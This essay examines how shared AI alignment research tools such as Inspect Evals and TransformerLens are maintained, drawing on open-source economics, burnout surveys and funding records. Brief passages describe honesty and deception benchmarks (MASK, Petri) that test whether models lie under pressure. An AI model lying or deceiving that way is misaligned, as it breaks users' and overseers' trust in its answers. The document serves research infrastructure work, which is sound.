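# Keeping shared alignment research tools alive: lessons from research on open-source software

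## What shared alignment tools are and how open-source projects are kept running

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of this work is done with software. To test whether a model lies under pressure, a researcher needs a set of questions, a program that sends them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers. Someone studying what happens inside the model needs a program that can read the numbers it computes as it runs. Research groups seldom write all of this themselves. They download it for free from projects that other people, often very few, maintain.

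Most of these projects are open source, meaning their developers publish the source code and let anyone use, change and share it. According to JJ Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* (2024), many organisations kept private versions of the same tests instead of sharing them, so they repeated one another's work and nobody outside reviewed it.

### Libraries, evaluation harnesses and datasets

A library is ready-made code that other programs can use. TransformerLens is a library for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained model has learned by examining its internals. A researcher can use it to load a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) are public, run the model on a sentence, and save the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to its output. The researcher can also overwrite or delete some of those values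 during a run. If deleting one component's values changes the output, that component probably helped produce the original output.

An evaluation harness is software that runs tests on AI models in a standard way and records the scores. One example is *Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, released in May 2024. Its documentation divides a test into a dataset of inputs and target answers, a "solver" that obtains an answer from the model, and a "scorer" that marks it. The introductory example uses a dataset of short stories about who knows what. In one story, Noah leaves the patio, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. The solver asks the model to reason step by step, collects an answer and has the model criticise that answer. The result is free text rather than a single word, so the scorer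 is also a language model, which compares the answer with the target, "pantry".

Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for the Inspect harness. It has more than 120 evaluations, according to its *About the Register*. Researchers use them to compare models, to check that they have set up a new model correctly, or as a starting point for their own tests.

The AI company Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has since handed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Petri uses two models in place of a fixed list of questions. An "auditor" model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour such as deception. A researcher can use Petri to test a hunch about how a model might behave with minutes of hands-on effort.

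Datasets make up the rest of the infrastructure. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes MASK, for example, as a set of 1,000 samples for testing whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with earlier ones. A dataset's questions or target answers can be wrong, which makes every score based on them inaccurate.

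Serious work now depends on these tools. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, gave up its internal evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and the evaluation group METR built its own platform on Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Sharing tools saves work, but if a widely used evaluation contains an error, everyone who relies on it inherits that error. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who maintain Inspect Evals, acknowledge this risk in their own collection in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*.

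### How an open-source project works

A licence is a legal text that developers attach to their code to give others permission to use it. Without one, ordinary copyright applies. *Roads and Bridges*, Nadia Eghbal's 2016 report for the Ford Foundation, cites an informal count in which only 15% of 1.6 million projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had specified a licence. Some of the programmers Eghbal spoke to did not care about licensing, and others thought they could add a licence if anybody asked.

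A project's code, its history and its reported problems are kept in an online repository. A user who finds a fault or wants a new feature files an issue there. A user who can also write the fix may submit a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must review before it becomes part of the project. Maintainers have the authority and the duty to review changes, fix faults and release new versions. Some projects name them formally, but in others, as Eghbal found, people become maintainers because they wrote the original code or do most of the work.

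A release is a numbered version that users install. Many projects give releases three-part numbers that indicate the kind of change made. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, the last part goes up for a fix, the middle part for a new feature, and the first part for a change that may break users' own programs, such as removing an evaluation.

Nearly every program also has dependencies, which are other pieces of software that it needs to run and whose changes can break it. The package page for *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (Inspect Evals, 2026) lists fifteen, and most of those have dependencies of their own. Even a tiny dependency can matter. In 2016 a programmer in a trademark dispute with npm, a service that distributes JavaScript code, withdrew every library he had published there. One of them, left-pad, was a few lines long, but hundreds of other projects referred to it. So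 many of them broke that npm restored it against his will, as Eghbal recounts.

Finally, the licence allows anyone to make a fork, a copy of the project that others develop separately. GitHub also uses the word for the temporary copy in which a contributor prepares a pull request. WordPress, the publishing software, began as a fork of an older blogging program. Forks can also put pressure on a maintainer. In 2008 a group of Python programmers forked Setuptools, a basic tool for the language, because its author accepted few fixes from others, and the two versions did not merge again until 2013. The right to fork lets others continue a project after its maintainer loses interest, but only if someone is willing to take it over.

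### One repair from start to finish

A fault that hit Inspect Evals in 2025 shows how these pieces depend on one another. Many evaluations fetch their questions with `datasets`, a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some older datasets on its site came with a short script that assembled the data on the user's machine. Version 4.0.0 of the library dropped support for these scripts. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user trying to load a well-known language dataset got the message "Dataset scripts are no longer supported" and asked what was wrong. The library update caused the error, not the user's code or the data. In *Inspect Evals*, a funding application on Manifund from autumn 2025, the maintainers cite the same update as a case where evaluations stopped working entirely.

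Under Inspect Evals' current rules, a user who runs into such a fault files an issue and uploads the log of the failed run. The maintainers now accept pull requests only from contributors they have already approved, so in most cases the user can't submit a fix.

A maintainer then reproduces the fault and chooses a remedy. One option is to "pin" the dependency, which means requiring the old version of the library. Careless pinning can cause conflicts, because evaluations in one package share one installation and another evaluation may need the new version. The maintainers of Inspect Evals ran into such conflicts as the collection grew. Another option, suggested in the forum thread, is to load a copy of the dataset that needs no script. This takes a one-line change, but someone still has to confirm that the copy has the same questions and answers as the original.

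Testing a change takes longer than making it. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* calls for automated tests of any code whose logic has changed, and for a trial run of the whole evaluation on a few samples, with a review of the transcripts where relevant. Checking that the scores are still right is harder. Abbas and colleagues run leading models on part of the dataset and check that the results fall within 5% of those from the original implementation. They report that mismatches are fairly common because benchmark authors often don't publish the exact settings they used.

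Running a large evaluation also costs money, so contributors often run only a random sample of 10% to 20% of the questions, or as many as $100 will cover. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise. If a model's true score on a 1,000-question benchmark is 50% and the maintainer reruns 100 of the questions, the standard error of the new score is roughly √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. Even after a perfectly faithful repair, the new score would differ from the true score by more than five points about three times in ten. The check will therefore catch a large error but may miss a small one.

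The maintainer must also decide whether old and new scores remain comparable. Inspect Evals gives each task a version made of a number and a letter, starting at 1-A. The number goes up when a change could alter the results, and the letter when a change could break the commands for running the task. The documentation lists MASK at 2-A, so its maintainers have already made one change after which new honesty scores may not be comparable with old ones. A researcher who plots scores over time without checking the version could mistake the effect of a change to the task for a change in the models.

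After that, the pull request goes through automated checks, a first review by a language model, and review by a person, usually within a couple of days. Once a maintainer accepts it, the repair waits for the next release, when somebody gathers the notes on what has changed, gives the code a new version number and publishes it. The evaluation runs again once the user upgrades.

This user could at least tell that something was wrong, because the evaluation stopped. The Manifund application also describes evaluations that begin to work differently after a dependency changes, without anyone noticing. Users don't file issues when the results still look plausible. The dependency also keeps changing. Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026) came out on 9 November 2026, and the version of Inspect Evals released two weeks later requires at least version 4.8.5 of that library, with no upper limit.

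### Creating a tool and maintaining it

That repair only made the evaluation work as it had before, and this is the main difference between maintaining a tool and creating one. Creating a tool has an end, or at least a first release that people can announce and cite, but maintenance continues for as long as anybody uses the tool, and much of its timing depends on other people's decisions. For example, recent entries in UK AISI's list of changes to Inspect include fixes for Claude models that the software did not recognise, for long responses from Google's Gemini, and for version 28 of Docker, a program that isolates the code under test.

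A tool's creator and its maintainers can also be different people. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he was frustrated by how little public software existed for looking inside models. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain it now. The library can load more than 9,000 models, and its third major version changed how it loads them. The old interface rearranged a model's weights by default to make analysis easier, while the new one leaves them as published, so the same experiment can yield different internal values. Unlike someone creating a new tool, the maintainers had to support users with older experiments, so they added a compatibility mode, wrote a migration guide and kept the old interface available.

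*Taking Roads and Bridges Literally*, an essay of June 2026, lists six kinds of upkeep: test coverage, documentation, speed measurements, security review, compatibility with different platforms, and dependency updates. Upkeep also includes answering issues and reviewing pull requests, which take up much of the time at Inspect Evals. The amount of work varies enormously, and the effort of building a tool is a poor guide to the effort of maintaining it. Eghbal describes a small library for iPhone apps that took its author an hour or two a month, and a documentation service whose two maintainers worked on it full-time without a steady income.

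### How research on the problem began

Few people outside these projects asked who maintained them until April 2014, when engineers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found a flaw in OpenSSL. Two-thirds of web servers used this free encryption library to protect passwords and card numbers. The flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, let attackers capture that information from vulnerable servers. It had been in the code since the end of 2011, but nobody had reported it.

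Reporters then looked at who maintained the library. Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* reported four maintainers and an annual budget below $1 million. Eghbal reports that nearly all the money came from consulting and contract work, that donations had never passed $2,000 in a year, and that there was enough to pay one full-time developer. Both accounts can be true, since a maintainer need not be an employee. Funding increased after Heartbleed, but only for a few years.

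Eghbal, who had worked in venture capital, first assumed that open source was a well-supported public good, but dropped that assumption after talking to maintainers. *Roads and Bridges* argues that free code is infrastructure that anyone can use and that needs regular upkeep, like a public highway. According to figures Eghbal cites, 57% of US public spending on transport and water infrastructure in 2014 went to operating and maintaining what already existed. Open-source software had no comparable budget. The report draws mostly on interviews, blog posts and project histories, so it is good evidence that the problem existed and of how maintainers experienced it, but weaker evidence of how common it was.

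Even so, it had a large influence. ;login:'s *Open Source Project Health* (2020) credits it with shaping the discussion that followed Heartbleed, and the Ford Foundation later joined with the Sloan Foundation and other donors to fund 13 research grants on digital infrastructure.

The comparison between software and bridges has limits. Eghbal noted at the start that software is cheap to build, that it changes quickly, and that no central body decides what gets built or used. *Taking Roads and Bridges Literally* adds that inspections are recorded differently. Inspectors visit most American road bridges every 24 months and file a dated rating even if nothing is wrong. A programmer who reads through a library and finds it sound almost never publishes the fact, so when a library has no reported problems, it may be that nobody competent has checked it.

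## Why useful shared tools get too little support

Someone who reads through a library and confirms that it is sound helps everyone who uses it, but does all the work alone. Economists' standard explanation of why people leave such work undone fits shared research tools fairly well, although experiments contradict one of its best-known predictions and people do write a great deal of free software.

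### Public goods and what they are worth

A public good is something that many can use without using it up, and that its supplier cannot easily withhold from people who don't pay. Street lighting is a textbook example. Open-source code fits the definition closely, since one group's copy of TransformerLens leaves no less for the next group and the licence lets anyone take one. (Users do use up maintainers' time, so theories of common pools such as fisheries suit that better.)

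In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should supply. Everyone enjoys the same unit at once, so society should keep adding to the good until the benefit of one more unit, summed over all users, no longer exceeds its cost. For a yes-or-no decision with n users, the rule is to provide the good if

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > C,

where each b is one user's benefit and C is the total cost.

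Suppose ten research groups rely on the same evaluation harness. A year of maintenance costs $120,000 and saves each group $40,000 in staff time. The savings add up to $400,000, so together the groups would be $280,000 better off with a maintainer. But a group that paid alone would spend $120,000 to save $40,000, so no single group will do it.

They could split the bill at $12,000 each. The trouble is that a group can drop out, keep its $12,000 and still use the harness, because the other nine would find it worth going ahead at $13,333 each. Economists call this free riding. The arrangement can survive several dropouts, since even four groups paying $30,000 each would come out ahead. Every group, though, would rather be one of the six that pay nothing. An organiser can't just ask the groups what maintenance is worth to them and bill them accordingly, because each would have a reason to understate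 the figure. (Some donation schemes use matching formulas to get around this.)

A company selling the harness could cover its costs by charging each group $13,000. Releasing the harness under an open licence gives up that option. But that price would exclude a student to whom the harness is worth $500, even though one more copy costs nothing.

Eric Raymond, a programmer and early advocate of open source, argued in *The Inverse Commons* that free riding does not get worse as the number of end users grows, because users who never look at the code add little work beyond some silly questions, most of which a page of frequently asked questions can handle. He is right about copies, since an eleventh group that pays nothing doesn't by itself raise the $120,000 bill. His argument is less convincing for research tools, because their users tend to bring new models, new operating systems and real faults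 to report. Raymond also accepted that people may do too little of the work if they aren't paid.

The sum of the benefits is hard to measure for real software. The best-known attempt is *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Chad Whitacre, an open-source advocate then employed at the software company Sentry, explains the method in his critique, *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (2024). Hoffmann and colleagues used a standard formula for programming effort to estimate that the packages in wide use at the end of 2020 would cost $4.15 billion to write if each were written once. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the estimated number of companies using it, which gave a total of $8.8 trillion. Companies spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so they conclude that without open source, companies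 would have to spend about 3.5 times as much.

The larger estimate oddly assumes that every company would write its own version of all the software it now gets for free. Whitacre objects that companies would buy the software instead. In an appendix, the paper considers a case where one firm writes each package and sells it, and the total drops to $177 million. That can hardly be the full value either, because it is far less than the cost of writing the packages once, and buyers often value a product well above its price.

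The example of the ten research groups illustrates the problem with the $8.8 trillion estimate. The same method would value their year of maintenance at ten times $120,000, or $1.2 million, which is three times the $400,000 it is worth to them. A group that gains $40,000 from maintenance would do without it rather than spend $120,000 to replace it. BetaNews' *Putting a value on open source* (2024) compared the $8.8 trillion with a world GDP of $109 trillion, but GDP is a yearly flow and the $8.8 trillion is the one-off cost of rewriting. The estimates do show how much duplicated work sharing can avoid, but they don't show how underfunded maintenance is, because they measure the cost of writing software, not of maintaining it.

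### Waiting for someone else to fix it

None of the ten groups would gain enough to justify doing a year of maintenance alone, but many individual tasks would be worth doing for a single group. For example, restoring an evaluation after a dependency update might take a day, which may be worth it to a group that needs the evaluation. That group would make the repair if it were the only user, but when there are others, it may wait for one of them to do it.

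The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) to study how responsibility gets diluted in a group. Each of n players decides, without consulting the others, whether to act. If at least one acts, everybody gets a benefit b. Anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, nobody gets anything.

Suppose every player acts with the same probability p. A player who acts is sure of b − c. A player who waits gets b unless all n − 1 others also wait, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, or everyone would prefer the better one:

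b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

This gives (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n players wait is (1 − p)^n, which is therefore (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If a repair takes effort equal to half its value to each user (c/b = 0.5), two users will each act half the time, and the probability that nobody acts is 0.25. That probability rises to 0.42 with five users and 0.46 with ten, although the repair's combined value to ten users is twenty times the effort it takes. Adding users beyond ten changes little because the probability cannot exceed 0.5. Making the repair easier has a much larger effect. If c/b falls to 0.1, the probability that none of the ten users acts is only about 0.08.

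*Open Source Software* (Johnson, 2002) applies similar reasoning to programmers who could each write a program that all of them would use. In this model, programmers know their own costs and benefits but not anyone else's. A larger community is more likely to include somebody who finds the job easy, but it also gives each member more reason to wait for someone else to do it. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) describes an early version of the model, whose main result is that adding potential developers does not necessarily make it more likely that anyone writes the program. Johnson offers this as a possible reason why some useful programs never get written.

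In laboratory experiments, people volunteer much more than the theory predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost some people €5 and others €8. The table compares the results at €5 with the formula's predictions.

| Group size | Predicted share who act | Actual share who acted | Predicted chance that someone acts | Groups in which someone acted |
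|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% of 33 |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 52% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 51% | 1 of 1 |
| 103 | 1% | 21% | 50% | 1 of 1 |

At €8, someone acted in only 41% of the groups of three, but again in every larger group. There were few large groups, so that result is weaker evidence than it looks. The individual decisions are more informative, and about a fifth of people volunteered where the theory predicted hardly any. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, whereas the theory predicted the opposite.

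So the experiments suggest that large groups waste effort by duplicating it, and it would be wrong to conclude from the formula that a tool with many users is likely to have nobody who will fix it. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have supplied. Software users duplicate work in a similar way when several groups each repair a private copy of the same test, as Allaire observed before Inspect Evals existed.

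One reason so many people act may be that some want to be the one who helps, even when somebody else would. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) looked for such people in *Let Me, or Let George?*. All but one member of each group received a $10 bonus. Any of them could give up $1 or $4 of it, depending on the session, so that the volunteer and the member without a bonus each ended up with $9 or $6. Only the first volunteer had to pay. Someone who just wanted the other member to be helped would wait until the last moment, so the experimenters counted the people who volunteered at the first possible instant. When helping cost $1, 22% of subjects did so if helpers stayed anonymous and 36% if the experimenters announced their names. At $4, the shares were 15% and 19%.

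Bergstrom and colleagues think that people of this kind explain the success of projects such as Linux, the free operating system. The arithmetic supports this. If 15% of users are like this, the chance of finding none among ten users is about 20%, and among fifty it is below 0.1%. But giving up $4 once is very different from answering issues every week for years, and the share of eager helpers fell when the price rose from $1 to $4. Subjects also knew that somebody needed help, whereas even a very willing user has no reason to help when a dependency changes an evaluation's scores without anyone noticing.

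Players in the basic game are all alike, but users of a library differ. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) tested what happens when one member can act at a lower cost in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*. A "thief" could take 50 units of money from each of two or five victims, and any victim could pay to recover everyone's loss. When all victims faced the same cost, people in larger groups acted less often. When one victim could act for 25 units and the rest had to pay 35, the groups came to rely on the lower-cost victim.

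In a software project, the person who can make a repair with the least effort is usually whoever wrote the code or already maintains it. Leaving the repair to that person is efficient each time and solves the coordination problem. In the experiment, however, the researchers assigned this role at random each round, so nobody had to carry it for long. A maintainer keeps the role and gets faster with practice, which gives everyone else more reason to wait. Sharing the work among volunteers would help somewhat. Weesie and Franzen find in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* that sharing makes people more willing to act, though their model still predicts that larger groups will supply too little.

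### Why a first release pays better than upkeep

None of this explains why TransformerLens or Linux exists in the first place. Lerner and Tirole treat the decision to contribute as an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. The main cost is time, which a programmer could spend on paid work and an academic on research. Against it they set the programmer's own need for the software, the enjoyment of the work, and a reputation that may later bring job offers or the respect of other programmers. Reputation is a stronger motive when the right people can see the work and when good work is a clear sign of talent. (Companies have further reasons to release code, such as selling the hardware it runs on.)

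Lerner and Tirole's evidence comes from the histories of four projects: Linux, the Apache web server, the Perl programming language and the mail program Sendmail. In three of the four, the founders were trying to solve a problem in their own daily work. TransformerLens began that way too. But a programmer's own need tends to end. Lerner and Tirole cite a count of nearly 13,000 open-source contributors in which more than three-quarters had contributed only once. A researcher who has finished a paper can keep the old versions of a library and its dependencies, and gains nothing when somebody updates the library to work with next year's models.

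Enjoyment fades in a similar way, because programmers tend to take the interesting problems first. Lerner and Tirole point out that a project can survive this because people who already know the code can contribute again with little effort, but this only helps while those people stay.

Programmers who want a reputation also have a reason to join a project early. If it succeeds, later programmers will study and build on its first pieces, so the people who wrote them become known. User support, simple interfaces and compatibility with older versions do less for a programmer's name, because the people they help are often not programmers who could judge the work. Some programmers do compatibility work anyway. Somebody once made Linux run on Atari computers, which almost nobody still used, apparently to show that it was possible. Sendmail's developers, however, dropped compatibility with older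 versions to keep the program simple. They could do this because their users were system administrators who upgraded quickly.

TransformerLens's maintainers could not count on that, so they kept supporting older experiments. By this account they should expect little recognition for that work, but they did it anyway, so reputation can't be the whole explanation. Lerner and Tirole described their paper as a preliminary exploration and ran no statistical test. Their four cases were all famous successes, so they can't show how often maintenance fails because it goes unrewarded.

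It is even harder to get credit for reviewing other people's changes. Participants in a workshop reported in *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025) noted that measures based on code contributions leave out reviewing. Reviewing takes up much of the maintainers' time at Inspect Evals, and such measures would not count it.

### Academic credit

Universities reward researchers mainly for papers and the citations they receive. Software can earn citations too, but users often forget to mention it. The Carpentries' *Rewarding Software Sharing by Mapping Scientific Software* (2015) describes a spot check of ten papers whose research had used FFTW, a library for a common mathematical operation. Only one paper mentioned FFTW, and it did so because the details of the algorithm mattered to the result.

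Wanting credit can also keep researchers from putting their improvements where others would maintain them. Howison and Herbsleb (2013), in *Incentives and Integration In Scientific Software Production*, studied BLAST, a program that biologists use to find similar DNA and protein sequences. Staff at a US government centre maintain it as a service to science. Howison and Herbsleb looked for outsiders' improvements, interviewed eight people involved, and asked which changes had gone back into the main program.

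The BLAST team merged code from two computer makers and from a biologist who adapted the program for Apple computers. Five versions by people seeking academic credit stayed separate. These developers had good reasons to want a merger, since the BLAST team would have taken over the upkeep and users preferred the official program. But users of the official program cite the official paper, and one person feared that the improvements "would be consumed". The developers usually stopped updating their separate versions before long. In a few cases, the BLAST team reimplemented the idea itself.

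Howison and Herbsleb considered other explanations for why the changes were not merged. The changes were not too specialised, because some would have helped most users. Difficulty of merging did not seem to be the deciding factor either, because the one improvement built on a new version of BLAST, designed to be easier to modify, was also left unmerged. However, the evidence comes from a handful of cases around one program. For three of the five separate versions, Howison and Herbsleb had no interview and inferred the motive because the authors had published a paper.

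*Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) shows that a pause in activity is poor evidence that a scientific tool's author was only after a publication. The study covered 750 scientific projects that had gone at least six months without code changes and later revived. The pause followed the completion of a planned feature or milestone in 156 of them, and the completion of a piece of research in only 29. This is only partial evidence about why scientific software goes quiet. The records did not reveal the cause for 52.5% of the projects, and the sample contains only projects that revived, mostly popular ones, so it leaves out any tool whose author published a paper and never returned.

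Academic credit may matter less for alignment tools, because many of their developers work for companies, nonprofits or a government institute, where a manager can decide that maintenance is part of the job. UK AISI's work on Inspect seems similar to the official version of BLAST in this respect. AISI's engineers can fix a problem with a new model even if no one will cite the fix.

Inspect Evals is closer to the academic pattern, since it includes new implementations of other people's published benchmarks. A researcher who reports a score on MASK, the honesty test, can cite the benchmark's paper. The later change to the Inspect Evals version has no paper to cite, although the score may depend on it. Abbas and colleagues published a paper about their experience of maintaining the collection, but they can publish that account only once, while the repairs continue. A newcomer who wants to impress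 an employer also has more to show for adding an evaluation than for repairing one.

The history of TransformerLens is harder to interpret. Its creator moved on and others took over the upkeep, as the theory of credit would predict, but people hand over projects for many other reasons. A more direct test would be to repeat the FFTW check on alignment papers known to have used Inspect Evals and count how many name the collection and the version of the task. Until somebody does that, the case for academic credit is reasonable for Inspect Evals and weak for Inspect, whose maintainers are paid by an employer.

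## How user demand exhausts maintainers

An employer's salary guarantees a maintainer some hours for the work but does not limit the number of requests. Any new user may report a fault, ask for a feature or send code for review, while the number of maintainers often stays the same.

Suppose a library has N users, each makes r requests a week, and a request takes h hours to deal with. If the maintainers have c hours a week between them, the backlog changes each week by

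N × r × h − c hours.

If a library has 400 users who each make a request about every 40 weeks, and each request takes two hours, the maintainer gets 20 hours of work a week. A maintainer with 20 hours a week available can just keep up. If the library gains another 200 users, the work rises to 30 hours a week and the backlog grows by ten hours each week. After half a year the backlog reaches 260 hours, and a maintainer who takes requests in order won't get to a new one for 13 weeks.

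Each request can also take longer to handle as a project grows, because a change might break more parts. Volunteers who send code don't necessarily reduce the work. The maintainer doesn't have to write the change but does have to review it, and reviewing a careless pull request can take longer than writing the fix.

No real backlog follows this formula forever, because users give up on slow projects and maintainers react. Some maintainers work longer hours, and they are the ones at risk of exhaustion. Others leave requests unanswered or restrict what people may send, which shifts the burden to users.

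### How many maintainers quit

The usual figures on quitting come from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of businesses that use their software. In mid-2024, 437 maintainers answered its survey. Of these, 60% were unpaid, according to Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, and 45% had more than ten years' experience, according to heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit*.

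According to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of respondents had quit maintaining one of their projects and another 36% had considered it. Of these two groups combined, 44% cited burnout as a reason, which is about a quarter of all respondents. More of them cited other priorities in life or work (54%) or loss of interest (51%).

The question behind these figures was about leaving a single project, but some later accounts describe the 58% as maintainers who thought of leaving open source altogether. Someone who dropped one of five libraries years ago counts as having quit, so the 22% doesn't measure how many maintainers leave in a given year.

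The respondents also chose to take part. This could have inflated the figures if unhappy maintainers were keener to answer a survey about their working conditions. But people who had left open source completely were less likely to see the survey, which would lower the figures. The survey does not show which effect is larger. Tidelift also has a commercial interest in the subject, and it announced the results under a headline about how much more security work paid maintainers do.

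The survey answers are mixed on the role of user demand. Among maintainers who had quit or considered quitting, 36% said the work took too much of their time, down from 44% in the previous survey. The share who said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile rose from 32% to 38%. Burnout was common among these maintainers in 2024, but the survey doesn't show that workload had become a more frequent reason to quit.

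### What wears maintainers down

In *Burnout in Open Source* (2025), the psychologist Miranda Heath investigated what causes burnout among open-source developers. Heath describes burnout as physical and mental exhaustion that sets in when work takes more out of people than it gives back. For this qualitative study, Heath reviewed the academic literature, analysed 57 pieces of writing and other material from the open-source community, and spoke to seven developers, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*.

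Heath's report names six factors that contribute to maintainers' exhaustion. Workload is the one that follows directly from user demand, and difficulty getting paid makes it worse, because maintainers who need another job do their open-source work in the evenings. The work is also often unrewarding, since people who took up programming because they like building things end up sorting bug reports and managing other people's expectations.

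The fourth factor is toxic behaviour, including users who make demands as if they were customers and insult maintainers who refuse. The fifth is what Heath calls hyper-responsibility, where maintainers feel guilty about unanswered requests and believe that nobody else would do the work if they stopped. The sixth is pressure to prove oneself, for example to future employers. By October 2026, Heath (2026) had cut the list to five, leaving this one out.

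In the conference talk *burnout in open source*, Heath describes a spiral in which tired maintainers find it harder to control their tempers. Rude exchanges slow down the resolution of issues and put newcomers off, so fewer people share the work and the maintainers get more tired. Heath also points out that the less effort people put into a request, the more effort it takes to review, which leaves maintainers feeling that those people value the maintainers' time less than their own.

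This research is better at finding plausible causes than at ranking them. Heath collected material in which people discussed burnout, so the material can't show how many maintainers cope with the same demands without burning out. Most of it came from white men, as It's FOSS notes. Sentry funded the work through a scheme that asks companies to pay maintainers, and the report's recommendations include paying them. Sentry's interest is no reason to dismiss the finding on pay. The Tidelift answers partly support that finding, though Tidelift has a similar interest.

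### Inspect Evals from 2024 to 2026

Inspect Evals has better records of this problem than most projects, because its maintainers set response targets and estimated the hours they would need to meet them. The collection began in May 2024 as a few example tests for the Inspect harness. UK AISI formally announced it that November, when it held dozens of evaluations. Allaire invited outsiders to add more. In January 2025 UK AISI contracted Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, to manage it. The collection had more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025 and more than 90 by September.

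Volunteers wrote many of these evaluations. Abbas and colleagues describe five-week groups in which one project manager supervised five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first wrote a plan for turning a published benchmark into an Inspect evaluation. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan and then the draft code before the volunteer submitted the final pull request. The groups produced evaluations and trained new people, but a volunteer could leave after five weeks, and the maintainers then had to repeat manual tests whenever the evaluation's code changed.

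By autumn 2025 the project had more users and contributors than its budget could support. Arcadia asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5. UK AISI's budget was tight, and the contract sum now had to include 20% value-added tax, so capacity fell to 1.2. The September to November contract was worth £53,000.

In its application to Manifund, a site for charitable grants, Arcadia Impact explained what this would mean for users. Its maintainers aimed to give a first response to a pull request within three days and follow-up responses within 24 hours. They also aimed to respond to a reported bug within three days, which usually meant fixing it. From past data they estimated that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time. They expected to have fewer than 45. (The application gives no period for either figure.)

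More than a third of all the work would go undone, because the 68 hours were only the minimum for answering most requests on time. They left out growth in demand, urgent requests from prominent users that needed an answer within about a day, and preventive work, such as finding evaluations that run without an error message but give wrong results. A team that is short of hours will tend to drop preventive work first, since nobody is waiting for a reply.

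These estimates come from an organisation asking for money. Its application also quotes praise from contributors. One said that reviews usually came within 24 hours, and another said that five out of six came within three business days. Arcadia also reports that it set the targets because users and contributors had complained about slow responses. The praise and the complaints can both be accurate, because Arcadia had been paying some contractors out of its own budget and the cut in capacity was only beginning.

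Arcadia asked for $50,000 to get through the gap and received it from regrantors, people who award grants from a donor's money at their own discretion. Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, gave the last $20,000. The grant raised the three-month budget to about £90,000, enough for roughly three full-time staff. Arcadia said that without the grant it would have had to cut either management or engineering, and cutting engineering would have stopped most reviews and bug fixes. Hobbhahn and Nanda both said a larger funder should take over, since a grant for one quarter doesn't help with requests that arrive the next quarter.

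### How Inspect Evals reduced the load

On 8 May 2026 the Inspect Evals maintainers also stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep an evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it, which the maintainers add to a public register. The maintainers cite a collection of Helm charts (server software packages) that made the same change after outgrowing its single repository.

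Under the new system, maintainers no longer have to give every new evaluation a full quality review or make its dependencies compatible with all the others'. Users install each registered evaluation separately, so an update to one can't break another. The existing evaluations work as before but still need upkeep, so the change slows the growth of the maintainers' workload without removing the work that had already built up.

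This takes more of users' time. They have to install a registered evaluation from its author's repository, and most quality checks now warn them about problems without keeping faulty evaluations out. Researchers who want to know whether the scores match those in the original paper may have to make the comparison themselves, which a maintainer used to do. If the author loses interest, the register will still point to the code, but the maintainers of Inspect Evals have not promised to repair it. But researchers can now share an evaluation without waiting for a long review.

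For a while after this change, the maintainers still welcomed fixes to existing evaluations from anyone. By the release of 23 November 2026, Inspect Evals had announced the present rule, under which only approved contributors may submit fixes and everyone else sends logs. The notice gives no reason for the rule, but its effect on the workload is fairly clear. The maintainers no longer review strangers' code, and they get better evidence of each fault, but they or an approved contributor must now write every fix. The rule saves time only if reviewing outsiders' fixes took longer than writing them would.

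Requiring newcomers to get approval before sending in a first fix burdens users who could have made the repair themselves. They must wait or fix a private copy, which is the kind of duplicated work that Inspect Evals was supposed to end. The rule may also make it harder to find new maintainers, since volunteers can move into larger roles. Matt Fisher, a software engineer in Melbourne, joined Arcadia's engineering group as a volunteer in July 2024 and was its main senior engineer, on contract, by January 2025.

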